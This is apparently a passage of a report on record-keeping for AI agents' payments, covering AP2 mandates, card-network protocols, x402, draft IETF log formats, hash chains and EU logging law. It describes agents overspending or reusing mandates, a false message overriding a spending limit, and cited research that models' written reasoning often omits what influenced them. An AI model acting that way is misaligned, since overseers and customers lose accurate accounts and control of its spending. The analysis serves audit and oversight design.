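The supervisor couldn't use the hash to locate the mandate. The sender could include a link, but BIS warns that keeping payment details outside the message can cause delays, and that links may need the authorities' approval because of security risks.

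The customer's original request, the pain.001, comes closer to identifying the agent. Recent versions have an optional field for the name, provider and version of the application that created the request. The manufacturer could enter the purchasing agent's product name there, but the field is not designed to distinguish between fifty running copies. The interbank message has no matching field, so the entry would stop at the Dutch bank. For now, that bank's access records, such as which credentials the agent used to log in, are probably better evidence of who sent the request than anything the New York bank receives.

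### Swift's work on agents

Swift appears to have published no message standard or product for payments by AI agents, though it has raised the subject. Swift (2026) gave this year's Sibos, its annual conference, the theme "Digital finance for AI-driven economies". EconoTimes' *Sibos Wrap-Up Examines AI Agents’ Role in Financial Market Services* (2026) reports that speakers there from J.P. Morgan, GLEIF and the blockchain company Chainlink discussed how agents acting as market participants could affect the safekeeping and servicing of securities.

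Swift's most concrete project with a stated link to agents is a shared blockchain-based ledger. In Business Wire's *Swift’s Blockchain Ledger Ready for Use*, Swift announces that 17 banks are preparing to pilot live transactions in tokenised deposits, digital tokens representing money in bank accounts. It adds that the ledger "could support" agentic commerce in future. In March, Swift (2026) had described the ledger as a shared layer for companies' payments and treasury operations that validates and synchronises transactions between banks. A shared entry could give every bank in a payment the same reference to an agent's mandate, but the banks would first have to agree to record that reference.

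## Agent payment protocols

Interbank payment messages have no agreed field for an AI agent or its mandate. Technology and payment companies have written newer protocols that have an agent give some proof of its identity or authority when it buys something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates the fullest record, with signatures on the customer's limits, the basket and the payment. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is similar. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly shows a merchant that a request comes from an agent Visa has vetted. A payment over x402 leaves a public record of the transfer but not of what the agent bought.

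These protocols are meant to prevent fraud and settle disputes between buyers, sellers and banks. None specifies how long companies must keep the records or how a supervisor could obtain them.

### The mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced AP2 in 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, AP2 launched with three mandates, for the customer's intent, the cart and the payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a specific basket, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

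Suppose Maria, a shopper in Ohio, asks an agent to find her a winter coat and stays to approve the purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout, a file describing the purchase.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. A hash of the merchant's signed checkout links them.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen on Maria's phone, shows her the mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both with her key.
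4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds Maria's card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the mandate and returns a token, a code that stands in for the card number.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the basket hasn't changed and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout and signs a Payment Receipt. The merchant signs a Checkout Receipt.

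Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hashes and checks that they match. If the merchant had changed the price from $180 to $190 after Maria approved it, the altered checkout would no longer match either mandate.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore must not use a language model, and every company must check mandates with deterministic code, even if it uses an AI model for other work.

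The signature may not be Maria's, because AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key. The signature is then the provider's statement that Maria agreed, which is weaker evidence if she and the provider later disagree.

### When the user is away

If Maria wants the agent to shop while she is at work, she approves "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits, such as one winter coat for no more than $200 by Friday. They also contain the agent's public key, so that nobody without the matching private key can use them. When the agent finds a coat, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies receive both the open and closed mandates and check the purchase against the limits.

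| Record | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates (limits) | Not used | User or agent provider |
| Closed mandates (one purchase) | User or agent provider | Agent |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

If a merchant or wallet company can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that requires Maria to come back and approve the purchase herself.

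As with GLEIF's proposed mandate, the agent's key identifies the running copy that made the purchase only if every copy has its own.

To protect privacy, the agent reveals only the limits that matter for the purchase. If Maria also allowed the agent to spend $60 on gloves, the coat merchant doesn't need to see that limit. The merchant's copy of the open mandate may therefore be incomplete, and a supervisor who wanted all the limits would have to ask the agent's provider.

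AP2's rule against using one permission for several purchases looks weak because it relies on the agent's good behaviour, even though AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it receives a rejection. A faulty agent could ignore this and buy a $190 coat from each of two merchants, and each would see a valid mandate. The wallet company could notice if both payments went through it.

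Two gaps in version 0.2 matter more for trade between companies. It doesn't cover an agent that passes part of its mandate to another agent, and it doesn't establish that a person signing for a company had the authority to commit the company. GLEIF's proposed Agent Mandate Credential would establish that authority.

### What the card networks' schemes reveal

Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service the same year. According to GLEIF, both networks have processed agents' purchases in production since December 2025.

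Many merchants' websites block automated visitors because they may be copying prices or testing stolen cards. Visa's protocol addresses this by having the agent sign its web request. The signature covers the merchant's web address, a short period of validity, a one-time number and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The merchant looks up the agent's public key to check the signature. Visa's *Security and Trust* adds that Visa vets the companies behind the agents, ties payment tokens to specific agents, and is assigning distinct identifiers to purchases that agents start, so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

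Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. The Trusted Agents newsletter *The Agentic Shift* reports that Mastercard released it as open source and built it on Agent Pay and AP2. Verifiable Intent has three layers of signed credentials. The card issuer or another provider vouches for the customer's key, the customer signs the limits, and the agent signs the final purchase. Each company can receive only the parts it needs.

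| Party | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and tokens | Mastercard's Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | A vetted agent made this request, to browse or to pay | The customer authorised this basket |
| Card network | Which agent the token belongs to | The payment limits and the final amount |
| Customer's bank | An agent started the purchase | The payment details that the network passes on |

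If Maria's agent spent $240 against a limit of $200, the signature the merchant receives under Visa's protocol would still be valid, because it identifies the agent but does not include the limit. Visa's wider service for agents can compare a purchase with a customer's instructions, but a supervisor would have to get that comparison from Visa or the agent's provider. Under Verifiable Intent, the network could detect the excess and refuse the payment.

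### Paying for a web request with x402

x402 takes its name from a status code that the designers of the web reserved for payments and that websites hardly used for decades. Suppose an agent needs freight prices that a data company sells for 30 cents a request.

1. The agent asks for the data.
2. The company's server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, the stablecoins it accepts and the address of its wallet.
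3. The agent's wallet software signs permission to move 30 cents to that address. The permission has an expiry time and a one-time number.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed permission attached.
5. The server, usually through an intermediary, checks the permission and submits it to the blockchain.
6. The server sends the data and the blockchain's identifier for the payment.

The agent does not need an account with the seller. This is convenient when the agent buys small amounts of data from hundreds of companies, but as a result the seller may have no customer record.

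The public ledger shows the two wallets, the amount, the time and the intermediary that submitted the payment. It also puts all the payments on one blockchain in a single order, so a supervisor doesn't have to compare the clocks of different firms. Ling and colleagues found that the ledger doesn't show who controls the wallets or what the buyer asked for. It also doesn't show which agent made the request or whether the data arrived.

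*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that a market needs information on, among other things, what mandate limited an agent's payment and whether the service was delivered. The ledger shows neither. The seller's server log may contain the web request, and the buyer's log may contain the mandate. If both firms save the payment's blockchain identifier, a supervisor can join their logs to the ledger. But the supervisor first has to find the firms, and direct transfers between privately held wallets fall outside the travel rule, so there may be no financial institution to ask.

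### Comparing the evidence

| | AP2 | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Verifiable Intent | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signer** | User or agent provider, agent, merchant, processor | Agent | Credential provider, user, agent | Paying wallet |
| **Linking key** | Hash of the merchant's checkout | One-time number in the request; token in the payment | Hashes joining the layers | Blockchain's payment identifier |
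| **Record holder** | Agent, merchant, wallet company, network, processor | Merchant, Visa, bank | Agent, merchant, network | Public ledger; buyer's and seller's logs |
| **Retention** | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Ledger indefinitely; logs not specified |
| **Regulator's request** | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | Anyone can read the ledger; no procedure for the logs |

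Other laws fill some of the gaps. Banks must keep payment records for years under anti-money-laundering rules, whatever protocol the agent used. An ordinary retailer usually has no such duty to keep a Checkout Mandate, but it has a commercial reason to keep it while the customer can still dispute the charge, often about 120 days. If a supervisor asked for the mandate after a year, the bank might still have the payment record, but the retailer might have deleted the proof of what the agent was allowed to buy.

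As a partial remedy, AP2 suggests automating requests for a Checkout Mandate, using the transaction identifier in the Payment Mandate. A bank could then get the matching record from the merchant or the agent without exchanging emails. The current version doesn't specify the details, and someone would still have to decide whether a foreign supervisor could use the process.

### A coat that cost too much

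Suppose Maria told her agent to spend no more than $200, and while she was at work it bought a $240 coat with her debit card. The open Payment Mandate is the most important record because it contains the spending limit in force at the time of purchase.

If the limit in the mandate is $200, the open and closed mandates together prove that the agent overspent. They also show that the wallet company should have refused to issue a token. Maria has a strong case, and the dispute is mainly about which company pays her.

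If the signed limit is $250, the record counts against Maria's claim because the purchase was within the limit. Maria insists that she said $200. Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants, so it may have misread her message or added $50 for delivery. Maria may then have approved the mandate without reading it. Her signature proves that someone with access to her key approved the $250 limit, but not what she asked for.

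The original conversation could settle that, but AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep it. The agent's provider probably has a copy, but it might have to pay if the conversation showed that its software had changed the limit. If the provider had also signed the mandate in Maria's place, nearly all the evidence about her wishes would come from a company with a financial interest in the result.

PYMNTS notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Under the US rules for debit cards, someone who lends a card to a relative is generally liable if the relative spends too much, unless the cardholder has told the bank that the relative may no longer use it. It is unsettled whether the same rule applies when the cardholder lets an AI agent use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, warns that agents' payments may expose further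 gaps in the law.

None of these signatures shows that the coat merchant was genuine. The Green Sheet reports that Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found fake versions of British retailers' websites among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. A fake shop can sign a checkout and a receipt, so every hash might match even though Maria never received a coat.

### The six banks' proposal

On 22 September 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) asked for a record that would cover both gaps. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment.

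The banks' paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, sets out five principles: transparency, security, privacy and data protection, consumer choice, and compatibility between platforms. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* that the banks say unclear responsibility for an agent's actions leaves consumers unprotected. The banks also see a risk that merchants will face a surge of disputed payments. They will discuss proposals with policymakers, including a duty to disclose that an agent is involved in a transaction, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks also warn that agents may type customers' card details directly into websites or steer customers to payment methods with weaker protection.

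In Maria's case, the banks' record would include the message in which she said $200, so it would help establish whether she or the agent made the mistake, which AP2's signatures can't do.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. The bank also wants to avoid leaving customers unable to trace money that an agent has moved. But banks have a financial interest in the matter too. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-interest products, which would cost the banks money. Strict record-keeping standards would protect customers and could also slow competition for deposits.

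Payment companies had begun their own work before the banks published their call for standards, as *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) points out. On 10 September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a joint framework for identifying and verifying agents. Each network would keep its own risk controls, as The Straits Times reported in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Knowing which agent is trustworthy is useful, but it wouldn't show whether Maria had said $200 or $250.

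NatWest, one of the six banks, found in its research *Agentic payments* that merchants had other worries: losing direct contact with customers, competing only on price and paying new intermediaries. Some merchants are adding their own controls. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that Walmart planned, from November, to let customers set spending limits for agents and approve purchases. Walmart would then have a record of the limit that is independent of the agent's provider, but only for purchases from Walmart.

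Privacy is a serious objection to the banks' idea. People tell shopping agents about illnesses, pregnancies and debts, and if every bank received the whole conversation, it would learn far more than it needs to process a payment. The agent's provider could instead keep the conversation and put a hash of it in the mandate. A court or supervisor with a legal right to the conversation could then check whether the provider had changed it since the purchase. This would work only if the provider had to keep the conversation long enough, and the check wouldn't detect changes the provider made before the customer signed.

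### Negotiating on one protocol and settling on another

An agent can use more than one protocol in a single purchase. In one AP2 sample, the user authorises the purchase with AP2's mandates and the agent pays over x402. The hash of the checkout links the mandates, but the blockchain records only the wallets, the amount and a one-time number. If the Payment Receipt includes the blockchain's identifier for the payment, an investigator can use it to match the AP2 records to the blockchain transfer. Otherwise, the investigator has to search the blockchain for a transfer of the right amount at about the right time.

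A small change to the wallet software could put the link in the ledger itself. The software could use the checkout's SHA-256 hash as the one-time number in a typical x402 payment on the Base blockchain, since both are 32 bytes long. Anyone with the signed checkout could then find the payment, and the stablecoin's software would reject a second payment for the same checkout from the same wallet. The public hash wouldn't reveal the basket, because AP2 already requires merchants to use a type of signature that differs each time. Two identical baskets therefore have different hashes, and nobody can identify a basket by comparing its hash with another's.

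Links can also break when software converts a file to a new format. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a separate set of rules for online shopping that can carry AP2's mandates, requires the shopping platform to sign the full checkout, including the merchant's signature. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* also prescribes a standard way of writing out the data before hashing. Moving a space or reordering two fields changes the hash, even if the price and items stay the same. If an intermediary translated the checkout for another protocol and discarded the original, the record would fail the test for tampering even if nobody had falsified it.

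In the hypothetical purchase of machine parts, the agents might negotiate over Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, place the order with AP2 and pay by bank transfer. AP2's evidence begins when the supplier signs the checkout. If the sales agent agreed to 333 parts but then signed a checkout for 400, the signed record would show 400. The earlier agreement would be in the negotiation logs, which AP2 doesn't require the checkout to reference. The mandate's $40,000 limit should still stop this order, but a similar change within the limit would go through. The bank transfer also wouldn't be linked to the checkout unless the manufacturer copied the hash into the payment's free-text field.

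The industry is trying to reduce the number of separate systems. AP2's standardisation is moving to working groups at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, calls for open standards that prove a human's authorisation and limits. An analyst named Bareisis argues in American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that rival approaches must converge because incompatible ones raise costs and undermine trust.

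Until they do, supervisors may depend on whichever company translates between protocols. That company could be the only one whose records contain both the checkout's hash and the payment's identifier, and it may be a small software firm that no financial supervisor oversees.

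## Proposed log formats and duties to keep agent logs

Agent payment protocols produce signed mandates and receipts, but each company decides what else its agents log and how long to keep it. Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose common rules. One sets out the fields of a log record, another explains how companies could link their records, and the third has companies register records with an independent service. The IETF has not adopted any of the three. The EU has rules on AI logs and Singapore has guidance, but neither requires the owner of an ordinary purchasing agent to keep logs.

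### The drafts and their status

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record format. Under *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), each company would pass on shared identifiers so that a task can be followed from one company's agent to another's. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) covers registering records with an outside service.

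| Draft | Latest version | Expires unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif, record format | 19 August 2026 | 19 February 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz, linked records | 7 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |
| Emirdag, outside registration | 12 October 2026 | April 2027 |

Outside registration has the firmest basis, because it applies a general IETF method for registering signed statements, published as a proposed standard in June 2026. Work on linking records has had less support. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on the subject, which the IETF declined on 6 July.

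There are also many competing proposals. By late November, the IETF web page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, from the group behind the registration standard, listed 39 related documents. More than a dozen concern records of what AI agents do. Another, on agents' payments, has been discontinued by its author.

Some authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Sharif works for a security company, and the trust levels in the record format come from another of Sharif's drafts. Emirdag's employer, VERIDIC, publishes the specification that Emirdag's record is based on.

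### What one record contains

Sharif's format has 12 mandatory fields. For the payment in the invented purchase, they might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record ID | A random code unique to this record |
| Time | 10:00:04.210 UTC, with the date |
| Agent ID | buyer-17 at the manufacturer |
| Agent version | 2.1.0 |
| Session ID | A code shared by all records from this run |
| Action type | Use of a tool |
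| Action detail | The payment tool's name and a hash of the instruction |
| Outcome | Success |
| Trust level | L2: an outside authority vouches for the agent's identity |
| Record phase | Written after the action |
| Parent record ID | The ID of the previous record in the session |
| Previous hash | The hash of that record |

Like the log proposed in *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, the record stores the instruction only as a hash, so the $48,000 doesn't appear in the table. The company may enter the sum in an optional cost field and keep the raw data in a separate system. Other optional fields identify the model, the result of a sanctions check and any human who overrode the agent.

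Emirdag's draft requires records only for actions with outside consequences, such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. That would produce far fewer records than logging every use of a tool. In the April version, each record also has a list of references to other systems. If the manufacturer put the payment's UETR there, a supervisor could go straight from the agent's log to the banks' messages. The agent ID is less precise, because it belongs to a deployment and stays the same when the company restarts the agent or changes its model. Identifying one of fifty running copies requires another field, which is optional.

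The record phase shows whether the company wrote the record before or after the action. A record written after a payment can show that the money went out, but not that anyone checked the limit first. Sharif therefore requires high-risk systems to write one record before a payment and another after it.

The company fills in the phase itself, so it can easily enter a false one. In Sharif's worked example, a record labelled as written before a sanctions check includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check was over. An outside timestamp would be better evidence of when a record was written, and Sharif's format has an optional field for one.

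An agent that records its own actions could leave some out, so Sharif recommends that a separate program, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, write the records for agents at trust level L2 and above. As Sharif notes, such a program has no incentive to alter the records. But the manufacturer may own both the gateway and the agent, and would have the same reasons to hide an embarrassing purchase whichever one writes the log.

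### What a hash chain detects

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the whole record before it. Sharif uses SHA-256, which is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. Each record's hash is the remainder when (10 × the previous record's hash + the number in the current record) is divided by 97.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
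| 1 | The limit is $40,000 | 0 | 36 |
| 2 | The agent orders 400 parts | 36 | 81 |
| 3 | The agent pays $48,000 | 81 | 19 |

For record 2, 36 × 10 + 400 is 760, which leaves 81 when divided by 97. Record 3 then contains the 81.

If someone at the manufacturer later changes the limit in record 1 to $50,000 to make the payment look legitimate, the hash of record 1 becomes 45. Record 2 still contains 36, so a checking program reports the mismatch. This hash has only 97 possible values, so a forger could soon find another limit that gives 36, but no existing computer could find a match for a SHA-256 hash.

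The chain does not expose three other kinds of manipulation:

- **An event nobody logged.** Suppose the purchasing manager did raise the limit, and the manufacturer keeps the message out of the log so that it can blame the agent's provider. The three records still fit together perfectly.
- **A missing end.** If the manufacturer deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, so its absence would look odd, but a crash can also leave a session without one.
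- **A rebuilt chain.** The manufacturer can change the limit to $50,000 and then recalculate everything after it. Record 2 now contains 45 and has the hash 74, and record 3 contains 74 and has the hash 46. Every link is correct. Signatures don't help if the manufacturer holds the signing key.

The last record is also easy to edit, because no later record contains its hash. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate system, which would protect every record except the closing record.

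### Registering records with an outsider

A transparency service is an organisation that keeps a permanent list of signed statements. To register a statement, the service checks that it meets the service's rules, adds it to the list and issues a receipt. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, the standard published in June, compares registration to using a notary.

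Emirdag applies this to agents in four steps:

1. The company that runs the agent signs a record and sends it to the service.
2. The service checks the signature, the previous hash and the record's number in the sequence. It also rejects a record if the company says it captured the event more than five minutes earlier.
3. The service adds the record to a ledger from which nobody can remove it, and returns a signed receipt with the record's hash, its number and the time of admission.
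4. A supervisor later compares the company's log with the service's ledger.

| What the manufacturer does | Hash chain alone | Every record registered at once |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the limit in record 1 | Detected | Detected |
| Deletes record 3 | Missed | Detected, because the ledger has three records |
| Changes the limit and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Detected, because the ledger ends in 19 and the new chain in 46 |
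| Never logs the manager's message | Missed | Missed |

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a competing draft, also relies on registration to expose conflicting versions and logs with the end cut off. But the supervisor has to ask the registration service directly. If the manufacturer handed over only the first two records and their receipts, both receipts would be genuine and wouldn't show that later records were missing.

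Delay also weakens the protection, because a company that registered its records once a day would have until the evening to rewrite them. Emirdag's five-minute rule limits the gap between capture and registration but not the gap between the event and its capture, so at noon the manufacturer could register a new record stating that the manager had raised the limit at 9 a.m. The record would pass the checks, but its receipt would show noon and its number would place it after the purchase. In a dispute about authority, the time on the receipt is better evidence than the time in the record.

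Emirdag suggests that a gap in the numbering would reveal a suppressed event. That works if the company numbers a record and then withholds it. If the company never creates the record, the next event gets the next number and there is no gap. Toraman's wording has become more cautious on this point. The June version describes its receipts as records of what an agent did, while the August version refers to what the agent "was recorded as doing".

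If a company never logged an event, finding it usually requires another party's record. The Dutch bank would have a record of the $48,000 payment even if the manufacturer had none. The manager's message would be harder to find, because it may never have left the manufacturer.

If the company and the service collude, they can invent or suppress records. Emirdag calls this the fundamental limitation of a two-party system. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that companies worried about a corrupt service register their records with several services. In the hypothetical purchase, the supplier could provide a cheaper safeguard by keeping the manufacturer's latest hash with each order. The supplier has no reason to help the manufacturer rewrite the log unless both want to hide the same thing.

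### Following a task across companies

Registration protects each company's records but does not connect them. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

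In one proposed design, the first agent attaches a trace ID to the request, and every later agent passes it on. Each record also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the record that led to it.

| Company | Event | Trace | Record | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's agent provider | User asks for the cheapest flight to Rome | 8fd2 | U1 | None |
| User's agent provider | Agent asks the agency for the cheapest flight | 8fd2 | U2 | U1 |
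| Booking agency | Agent asks the airline for any seat that day | 8fd2 | B1 | U2 |
| Airline | Agent sells a business-class seat | 8fd2 | A1 | B1 |

An investigator collects every record with the trace 8fd2 and follows the parents back from A1 to B1, U2 and U1. The word "cheapest" disappears at B1, so the agency's agent was at fault. The sequence is clear even if the clocks differ, as with linked share orders. If the user's agent had also booked a hotel, the hotel records would have the same trace but branch from a different parent.

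Kühlewind and Birkholz also propose a record for each change of authority, showing the old and new permissions, what prompted the change and who made it. In the hypothetical purchase, that record would show whether the manager had raised the limit from $40,000 to $50,000, and when.

If the booking agency has deleted its log, the trace still connects the sale to the user, but A1 points to a record that no longer exists. The investigator can't tell whether the agency changed the request or the airline ignored it. The draft acknowledges that the architecture doesn't solve the problem of a company that refuses to record what happened.

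Companies don't yet have an agreed way to pass these identifiers on. An existing web standard carries trace identifiers between computer systems, but it would need additions for identity, delegation and authority. Kühlewind and Birkholz list those additions as future work, and the field names in their examples are placeholders.

The drafts use the word "parent" differently. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft and in Emirdag's, it can refer to the task that caused an action. In Sharif's, it refers to the previous record in the same session, and the format has no trace identifier shared between companies. Software that merged the two kinds of log without accounting for this difference could present two unrelated actions as cause and effect.

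Companies also have good reasons not to share the identifiers. A supplier that received the full chain could learn who else was involved in a purchase, roughly how large the job was, and perhaps that the manufacturer had already asked two rivals for a price. The May version of *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests replacing the chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves a company. The company would keep the list that links the code to the real chain. That protects trade secrets, but a foreign supervisor would need the company's help at each border the task had crossed.

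No one is responsible for matching the records, whereas a central repository does this for US share orders. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on companies using the identifiers consistently. If a programming error removed the parent IDs from a freight firm's log, the loss might go unnoticed until an inquiry a year later.

### Who has to keep agent logs

The EU AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Act may also cover a company based outside the EU if it sells the system in the EU or if people use the results there.

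The Act originally applied these duties to its main list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, the date in Sharif's draft. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 and to apply the duties to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Sharif also reads the Act too broadly. The draft treats four details, including the period of each use and the people who checked the result, as general logging requirements, but the Act requires them only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces.

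The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit checks on individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary purchasing, such as buying machine parts or a winter coat. The manufacturer's agent could come within the Act if the company also used it to select freelance workers, and so could a shop's sales agent if it assessed customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments. The company that hosts the model has separate duties if it offers a general-purpose model in the EU, but these are to document the model, not to log each customer's use.

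Singapore's guidance covers more agents but does not bind their owners. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in any industry. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. Emirdag notes that these guidelines explicitly cover AI agents, but they are for financial institutions, so they could affect the supplier's bank but not the supplier.

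The Financial Stability Board also held a consultation on AI in 2026. It cannot make law, and its recommendations are for financial authorities and institutions rather than manufacturers.

General bookkeeping law is more useful to a supervisor of the hypothetical purchase. Dutch businesses must keep accounting records for seven years, and Singapore companies must do so for five. These rules should preserve the order and the invoice, but they may not cover the messages in which the agents settled the price or the instructions the manufacturer gave its agent.

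The retention periods in the drafts are only suggestions. Sharif recommends a year for high-risk systems and six months for others, while Emirdag offers labels for periods of one to seven years. If a tax inspector asked about the $48,000 after three years, a manufacturer that followed Sharif's advice might have the invoice but no log. Storage is not much of an obstacle. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick, though the raw messages would take more space.

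### What to record, and what a model's reasoning proves

Records of actions are the easiest to verify because another party often has a matching record. The manufacturer's record of the payment should agree with the bank's, and its record of the order should agree with the supplier's.

The inputs matter more when a supervisor wants to know why an agent acted. They include the agent's instructions, the supplier's messages and any documents the agent read. If the $40,000 limit was missing from the text sent to the model, the software around the model probably dropped it. If the limit was there, either the model failed to apply it or something else in the text overrode it, such as a false message saying the manager had approved a larger amount.

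With the inputs and the exact model version, an investigator can also test an explanation. Suppose the agent overspends in 60 of 100 reruns with the original text, but in none of 100 when the investigator removes one sentence from the supplier's last message. That sentence is almost certainly a cause. If the agent overspent in only 2 of the 100 reruns with the original text, the difference could be chance, and the investigator would need more reruns. The investigator can run these tests only while the host still offers that version of the model.

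Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes "the manager has approved $50,000", an investigator can check the manager's email for the approval. If it is there, the email is the evidence. If it isn't, the model may have invented the approval or read it in a message that nobody kept.

The written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and choosing an answer in a test is simpler than buying parts. Even so, if the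 reasoning doesn't mention something, a supervisor should not conclude that it played no role.

Sharif and Emirdag both make the reasoning optional and record only its hash, which is little help if the company has deleted the text. Some model hosts also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the company never had the full text to keep.

Sharif's format has a field for the agent's confidence in a decision, which is 0.97 in the worked example. This number is not very useful unless someone has checked how often the agent is right when it reports 0.97.

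### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. A shopping agent's log may mention an illness, and the manufacturer's log may name its purchasing manager. But a tamper-evident log is meant to show when somebody removes a record.

Sharif proposes replacing an erased record with a tombstone, a short entry that keeps the record's ID, time, links and original hash, and gives a reason for the deletion. In the toy chain, the tombstone for record 2 would contain the hash 81. Record 3 also contains 81, so a checking program would accept the link even though the order for 400 parts had been erased.

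A company could misuse this by replacing an embarrassing record and citing privacy. The supervisor would still see that a record had been there, which they could not see if the company had cut off the end of the log. But without the record's contents, nobody could recalculate the 81 or check the original signature, which the tombstone is supposed to keep.

Emirdag's April version leaves erasure to the organisation that runs the transparency service but forbids it to delete anything. Companies therefore have to remove sensitive details before they register a record. They add the SHA-256 hash of each removed detail so that someone with the original can later prove what it was.

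Hashing gives little protection to a detail that is easy to guess, such as a Social Security number that is hashed only once. A date of birth is also easy to guess, since there are fewer than 45,000 possible dates over 120 years. Sharif's format has a similar weakness because a tombstone may keep a hash of the erased contents. Sharif accepts that a record can contain personal data even in hashed form.

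Adding a long random number to the data before hashing would prevent guessing, but neither draft requires it. The company would store the number with the original data, outside the permanent ledger, and delete both when it had to erase the data. The hash would stay in the chain, but nobody could then connect it to a person or a purchase.

Even without the contents, each entry in the permanent ledger of Emirdag's system shows the agent's ID, the time and the sequence number. A rival with access could use these to work out how often the manufacturer's agent was buying, so the service has to restrict who can see them.

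No technique can both erase a message and keep it for a supervisor, so the law has to give one priority. EU law already allows a company to refuse erasure if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A bank can rely on its duty to keep payment records. The manufacturer could cite a dispute over the extra $8,000, but once that was settled, it would have much weaker grounds for keeping messages that no law required it to retain.

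## The EU-US agreement on Swift data

Even if a company keeps an agent's log for years, foreign supervisors may have no right to read it. An agreement between the United States and the EU addresses this problem for one kind of record, the payment messages that Swift stores in Europe. Since August 2010, the agreement has allowed the US Treasury to obtain these messages, but overseers from outside the US government can block the Treasury's searches.

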